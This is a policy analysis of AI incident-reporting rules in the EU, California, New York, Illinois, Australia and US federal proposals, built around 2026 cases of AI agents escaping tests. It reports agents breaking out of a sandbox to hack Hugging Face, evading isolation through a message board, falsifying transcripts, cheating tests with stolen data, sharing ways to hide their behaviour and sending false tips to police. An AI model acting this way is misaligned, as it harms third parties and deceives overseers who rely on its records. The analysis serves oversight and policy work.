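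The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of training text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

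A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the training threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the amount of training suggests. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt it to do so by majority vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

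Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and relies on the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49) to define a serious incident. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office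 could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm. The time starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

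| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

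The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can explain the cause later. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and add a root-cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It must also report related patterns, such as near misses. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and the company must keep its records for at least five years.

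OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. METR's team completed its visits to OpenAI on 16 August. Four weeks is therefore a realistic time in which to learn something about why an agent acted as it did, while five days would have been much too short. The root-cause analysis is also closer to what another laboratory would need than anything in a data-breach notice or a securities filing.

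The Code also covers some events that cause no harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the Code. Companies must consider them when identifying risks, and a near miss can force a company to reassess its safety framework or update the model report it gives the AI Office. But Commitment 9 sets no separate deadline for near misses. If an agent broke out of a sandbox and stopped at a real company's login page, the AI Office might hear about it only in a later update.

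### Who has signed, and what signing means

The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta has not signed.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duty but must show compliance by other means. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not in itself violate the Act, although the Commission considers such commitments when it sets a fine. If OpenAI reported a serious breach on day nine, the AI Office would therefore have to argue that nine days was an "undue delay". That would be harder to argue against Meta, which never accepted five days as the right standard.

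### Was the Hugging Face report owed?

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether it had to.

On the strictest reading of Article 3(49), the attack was not a serious incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the definition arguably does not cover it, because nobody died or was hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, and the attack did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The last two points are open to some dispute. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, though the known exposure of personal data was small. Copying a code repository could be seen as harm to property, though it leaves the original intact. The definition, as DLA Piper quotes it, also refers to an incident or malfunction of an "AI system", whereas Article 55 concerns models. This matters less for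 agents, since a model connected to software that lets it act is a system.

A broader reading relies on the Code and on Commission guidelines that, as Fischer and Presta note, include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The attack clearly fits the Code's five-day category. A company could reply that the category covers only breaches that also cause one of the listed harms, but the category would then do little more than shorten some of the other deadlines. However, neither document is binding. The Commission cannot add a fifth kind of harm to Article 3(49) by publishing guidelines, and a court might find that it had tried to.

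Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite their article for the view that the breach was not reportable. Herbosch appears to be a member of the Scientific Panel, based on the list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's members advise in a personal capacity, so the article does not represent the Commission's position.

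OpenAI had signed the Code, its agents had thoroughly compromised another company's systems, and one of the two models involved reached the market that month. A later incident could differ on all three points and fall outside the duty. Suppose a company that hasn't signed the Code is testing an unreleased model, and an agent guesses a password at a Belgian warehouse firm, looks through the stock records and leaves. None of the listed harms has occurred, and the company has made no promise about cyber breaches. If the agent had instead entered a hospital's system and changed a dose, killing a patient, the incident would satisfy Article 3(49). The developer might still argue that the Act did not apply to its model.

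### Models that nobody has released

OpenAI's unreleased research model may fall outside the Act, whose definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Springlex, *Preamble Recitals*). Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

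A Commission official said the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison gives regulators a reason to care, but it has little support in the text of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face. The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this does little to help the Commission because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents off the internet.

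Other parts of the Act give the Commission more to work with:

- Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and the preamble mentions serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model.
- The preamble also suggests that a company's use of its own model can count as placing it on the market, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to serving customers and does not affect people's rights.
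- Commission guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, including versions that it never sells.

The guidelines could bring the research model within the Act if it shared its initial training with a model that OpenAI had released. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because OpenAI removed some context about the model's training from METR's report. The passage on internal use more plausibly covers models that do a company's everyday work than models in a hacking exercise. A model that writes the code for a developer's paid chatbot is arguably essential to serving customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

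If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face breach, was already available in the EU when its agents joined the attack, Article 55 applied to it regardless of the research model's status. The AI Office would then only need to decide whether the breach was a serious incident.

### The report on the German wiki

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report on the wiki but did not give the report's date. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis adds that the Commission did not say which provision OpenAI had filed the report under.

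The date would show how OpenAI interprets "without undue delay". If OpenAI learned of the wiki in June, as the researchers suggest, and reported it only in September, the delay would be hard to defend, assuming OpenAI had a duty to report it.

It probably had no such duty. The agents posted on a site that anyone may edit, so even the Code's cyber category is a poor fit. The moderator lost hours, but that is hardly serious harm to property. The Next Web observes that unintended model behavior with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a released model.

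Hennis offers two explanations for why OpenAI reported anyway. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", a point repeated in the Commission's reporting template, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just promised in public to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Both are plausible, but the second depended on publicity, and nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission knows whether the report came before or after Reuters began asking questions.

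The Code might have helped the company find the posts sooner. Hennis notes that it lists public forums among the places a company may monitor to see how people are using its models. But the Code does not require this, and a company searching forums for customers' misuse might not think to look for its own agents.

### What the Commission has done since

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel them to answer, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July). It first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen did not name the developers.

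On 14 October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules and had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), its security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

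In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Each company had answered two sets of questions by 24 November, and Regnier declined to give the number of incidents (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

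Accounts differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. But in early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this statement and Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or January.

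Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes information requests as the first of three powers that the AI Office is meant to use in sequence. The second is to evaluate the model, and the third is to require changes or take the model off the market. Proceedings that may end in a fine follow a separate procedure, set out in a regulation that took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission said it had not opened such proceedings against either company by early December. It has not found that either company broke the law.

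The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the reporting rules on high-risk systems. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That case would not depend on whether OpenAI had to report the incidents to the AI Office, so the Commission might never have to settle what Article 3(49) covers. The Commission would still have to show that the exemption for research does not apply.

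### How much the duty left to OpenAI

The AI Office received reports of both incidents, which is more than the older rules achieved, but this was partly because OpenAI chose to send them. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI knew of its own role, and Reuters was about to expose the wiki or already had. Because both cases were well publicised, they are little evidence of what a company does when nobody else has noticed an incident.

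The Commission asked in November how many incidents had occurred, which suggests that it did not have a complete count. A reporting duty based on harm could leave the count incomplete even if every company complied, because companies may never have to report a break-in that causes no serious harm. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen that they feared many incidents were going unreported.

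A broader definition would only partly solve this, since the provider would still have to notice the incident. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters argue that the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example by verifying companies' safety test results.

Article 55 also gives no direct help to the people affected. Neither it nor Commitment 9 requires a company to notify victims such as the wiki's moderator.

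## Critical safety incidents under California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", including those involving unreleased models. These laws have no equivalent of the EU AI Act's research exemption, which may have kept OpenAI's unreleased model outside that Act. But the definition is narrow, and California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it.

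The definition of a critical safety incident comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat it almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in those states and across the country. A gap in the shared definition would therefore affect nearly the whole country.

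### The four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | An event that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results | Spies copy the weights, and no injury follows |
| Catastrophe | Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | A cyberattack by an agent destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody |
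| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | An agent openly copies itself to outside servers and runs there harmlessly for a month |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives a customer but not its developer |

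A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

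The threshold for loss of control is much lower, since one injury is enough. But none of the statutes defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that breaks into a factory against its instructions but stops as soon as an engineer tells it to.

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this duty applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent under test takes over a hospital's ventilators, and its developer notices before any patient is harmed. Without an injury, this is not yet a loss-of-control incident, so these laws might not require the developer to warn anyone unless the agent also deceived the developer. A rule for emergencies should not depend on developers choosing to call the hospital, though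 most presumably would.

### Who must report, and to whom

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
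| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Public access to reports | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

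Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens just exceeds the EU's threshold, but it would need more than eight times as much training computation to fall under the state laws. Businesses that use a model, companies that test it for the developer and victims of agents that run on it have no duty to report.

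Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, can be penalized for failing to report, though smaller developers with equally capable models have the same duty. Even for a company just over the threshold, a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the maximum EU fine is at least 3%. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

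### The Hugging Face breach under the deception test

The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the deception part of the definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyzed that part in July, about a month before METR published its findings.

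The first question was whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its tests with stolen information, which could count as deceptive. But they might have just been using every available means to complete the task, and in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's report greatly strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. The agents used a message board to get around their isolation, and they also falsified small parts of some transcripts. Falsifying a record that the developer relies on to monitor an agent is deceptive by almost any definition. OpenAI could still answer that the falsifications were apparently experiments, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting security flaws rather than by misleading anyone. The statute requires the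 deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, so it may matter whether the falsifications and the break-in were connected.

The next element, that the deception occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, is easier to meet. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer, and Arnold and Llerena accept that this element was arguably met. A broader exclusion for anything that happens during a test would exempt nearly every breakout of 2026.

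Arnold and Llerena think the remaining element, that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills make an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial loss, so they consider it far from the mass casualties or damage that the statute describes.

The other side has a reasonable case, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, though not on the scale the definition requires. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 10,000, then raises it to 1 in 2,000 after a breakout. The risk is five times as high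 but still small, so the developer could defend either answer. A more pessimistic developer that had assumed 1 in 2,000 from the start could argue that the breakout demonstrated no increase.

### California's verdict

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to require a report whenever an AI company has a security incident.

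Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. Neither statement identifies the missing element, so another developer could not use them to work out whether its own incident was reportable. METR's findings would be a reason to reconsider if the office thought there had been no deception, but they might not change its conclusion if it thought the risk had not increased enough.

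Cal OES may not make the final decision, because California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53 and has announced an investigation into the breach. Under SB 53, a large developer can also be penalized for breaking its own published safety framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta could pursue either violation without proving that OpenAI owed the state an incident report.

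The other incidents fit the definition even less well. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. Anthropic's agents sent false information to the State Department and the Philadelphia police, but the statutes count only deception "against the frontier developer". No public account of the Medicare incident describes the agent misleading OpenAI. Deception would be easier to establish on the German wiki, where agents did share ways to hide their behaviour, but it would be much harder to show that posts on a dormant programming site demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties.

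### The circularity objection

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the deception test is circular. A company has to know whether its model deceived it, and what the incident shows about catastrophic risk, before it owes a report, but incident reports are supposed to help people find those things out.

The deadlines make this worse. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. If that had counted as discovering a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline like those in New York and Illinois would have expired on 23 July. METR's evidence of deception appeared on 26 August, after both dates. OpenAI had the transcripts throughout and may have understood them sooner, but it would have needed time to read them.

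New York and Illinois reduce the problem by starting the 72 hours when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe, without being certain, that the incident demonstrates a material increase in risk. But a developer that investigates slowly may reach that belief late, and one that stops investigating may never reach it. Anthropic reported alignment problems behind its own break-ins only in September, so it could have reached such a belief weeks after it found the break-ins.

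Every reporting rule requires some judgement. US medical device manufacturers, for example, have to decide whether a product "may have" contributed to an injury. But that wording requires a report when the connection is only possible, whereas "demonstrates" suggests that the developer needs fairly strong evidence. The deception test also requires several uncertain findings, and a company that can dispute any one of them has a reason not to report.

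The other three kinds of incident are less circular, because someone can usually establish that a person died or was injured. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, if a law requires reports only of deaths and massive damage, officials will learn little that they and the public don't already know.

### Why legislators chose a narrow definition

California's definition narrowed as SB 53 moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same set of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents so that it applied only when physical harm occurred.

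The politics of the previous year help explain this. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had told Newsom that the dangers behind the bill were "hypothetical". Wiener then wrote SB 53 as a compromise. A California State Senate press release described it as writing companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law, a more modest aim than recording everything that goes wrong with AI. The legislature also wrote in the bill's findings that it wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

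New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* describes a "safety incident" that could include a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face breach would have fitted this version better, because the definition required neither injury nor deception. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach showed an increased risk, so the original wording would not have removed the circularity.

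Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the New York bill or replace its entire text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised by adopting much of California's text. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline but lost its wider definition of an incident. Developers gained a single test for all three states, but that test reflects political bargaining as much as a considered view of which AI failures officials need to know about.

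The law firm Akerman thinks that Illinois legislators kept SB 315 narrow to avoid constitutional and political obstacles to state regulation of AI. They focused on dangers that few people would want left unregulated, and described the law as a stopgap until Congress acts. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) records that the governor signed it on 6 July, two days before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment.

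These reasons justify a high threshold for costly obligations better than for a short, confidential report. A lower threshold can leave a regulator with too many trivial notices, as European data protection authorities have found, but few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office says the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

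### What a report must contain

The reporting forms in all three states need to cover only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could satisfy this reporting requirement in a few sentences. It could give the date and state that its agents had deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, that they had entered another company's servers, and that the model was being used internally. The report would not have to name the model or the victim. If the developer learns more, it may send an amended report but doesn't have to. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a signatory must send regular updates and a root-cause analysis.

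Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards hacking, how much the models' safeguards differed from those in public versions, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI and METR have since answered several of these questions for the Hugging Face breach, but no state law required them to.

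Investigators also need the evidence to be preserved. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, and Illinois requires large developers to keep their audit reports. However, none of the three laws requires a developer to preserve an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning or a copy of the model involved.

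A developer could therefore file a report on time and later delete the transcripts in a routine clear-out. METR could study the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and chose to share them. The EU rule for high-risk systems at least requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect an investigation. Other laws can make it a crime to delete evidence to obstruct an official investigation, but they are little help if no official knows there is anything to investigate.

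Two provisions could partly close this gap. New York's office may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident, and could use that power to demand a proper account of the causes. In Illinois, large developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, not its separate section on reporting incidents. But they would still have to examine whether a company followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because its framework must describe them. If a company promised in its framework to preserve logs, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty.

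### Has anyone filed a report?

The public cannot tell whether any developer has reported a critical safety incident in California. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal but shows no published reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

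The public has learned about incidents from other sources, which GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies as independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. A summary showing no reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that nothing met the definition or that developers failed to report. A summary with one or two reports would probably have to be vague, because so few companies train frontier models that details could identify the developer.

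Members of the public can use California's portal too, so the moderator of the German wiki could have filed a report without knowing which company was responsible. But the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies as critical, which an outsider would struggle to answer. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Officials may also learn about some failures from summaries that large developers must send the state of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets a different schedule. SB 53 requires developers' safety frameworks to address models that get around oversight, so a developer might describe an event like the Hugging Face breach in a summary even if it owed no incident report. But a company that makes no assessment has nothing to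 summarise, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to assessments without minimum standards rewards companies for assessing less.

Officials may also be able to do little with these summaries. The California and Illinois statutes let them pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but do not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. In California, a warning that a model had begun to evade its developer's monitoring could therefore stay with an emergency services office that has no express power under SB 53 to inspect the model. New York allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

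## Proposals to make misaligned behaviour itself reportable

Since the attack on Hugging Face, governments and researchers have proposed rules that would require reports of certain AI behaviour, whether or not it hurt anyone. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. They also differ on which behaviour should count. A regulator would receive quite different reports under the similar-sounding terms "misaligned behaviour", "loss of control", "control incident" and "near miss".

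### Australia's 18 recommendations

Australia's government ordered a rapid review after OpenAI told it about the Medicare incident. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and published them, but not the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".

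The government agreed only to consider a reporting duty when it accepted that recommendation. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers have promised to go further than the recommendation. They plan to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies will have to disclose hacks. But a duty to report hacks would be much narrower than a duty to report misaligned behaviour, and it is unclear which one Australia will get because there is no bill yet.

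In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have required OpenAI to tell the government more than a week earlier than it did, and perhaps more than a month earlier. According to the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny summarises, OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the government in mid-September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the access.

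Two other recommendations would have opposite effects on companies' legal risk. Under Recommendation 4, the government would explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident, including against the company. Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider new criminal penalties. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

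Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty if an employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would avoid a problem with hacking laws, which require somebody to have intended the break-in. It would still depend on harm, so harmless misbehaviour would not become reportable. It would also make frank incident reports riskier for the company, because a good report describes the steps the company failed to take.

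In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting.

### The FRONTIER Act

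In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill borrows the term "critical safety incident" from the state laws but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of its categories. As introduced, it would give developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations 72 hours to report any of the following, even if no harm resulted:

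- unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this;
- loss of control of a model.

Like the state laws, the bill does not define loss of control. If the term includes an agent breaking out of its test environment, the bill would have covered all the breakouts of 2026.

The reports would contain as little information as those under state law. The July version gives the official who receives them no power to demand documents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including one that a developer uses only internally, but would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The government might therefore have no grounds to act on an agent's harmless deception of its developer, even though the deception would be reportable.

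The July version would also have replaced the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. By early December Trahan had revised the bill to preserve stronger state laws. Members of Congress had made two other major proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An on-site evaluator might see an agent misbehave without waiting for the company to decide whether it was reportable.

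### The White House's demand and the voluntary practices

The White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October is still working out what companies should report and where they should send it. Hoefer writes that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Until that process exists, each company must decide for itself what counts as an incident and when the time for reporting it starts to run.

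The false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police shows why the starting point matters. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if Anthropic had told them the day it found the tip, the delay would have been about two months.

On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST (standards), CISA (cybersecurity) and the National Security Agency (electronic intelligence), published voluntary guidance with more precise definitions. The guidance uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or the measures that keep it under human oversight.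 Such an incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Most safety rules define a near miss by how close it came to causing an injury, but this definition depends on how close the agent came to getting past a control. If an agent tried three stolen passwords on the system that monitors it and all three failed, that would be a near miss even if the agent could not have hurt anyone.

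The definition has two weak points. It lets each company decide what counts as "significant", because the agencies have left a common severity score to future work. It also excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. A company therefore has to rule out an attack before it can be sure it has had a control incident. Ruling out an attack is easier than establishing why a model misbehaved, but it could still take days.

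### Triggers proposed by researchers

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. They suggest covering unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and events that expose safety or security failures. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but other events could also qualify. The events that meet their test will change as knowledge improves, so they want a regulator to be able to update the list without new legislation. They would also reserve narrow definitions for duties that cost companies a lot and use broad ones where a short notice is enough.

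A policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations. Two would widen the trigger, by adding near misses and by covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five concern what happens around the report:

- independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it;
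- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- a trial of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
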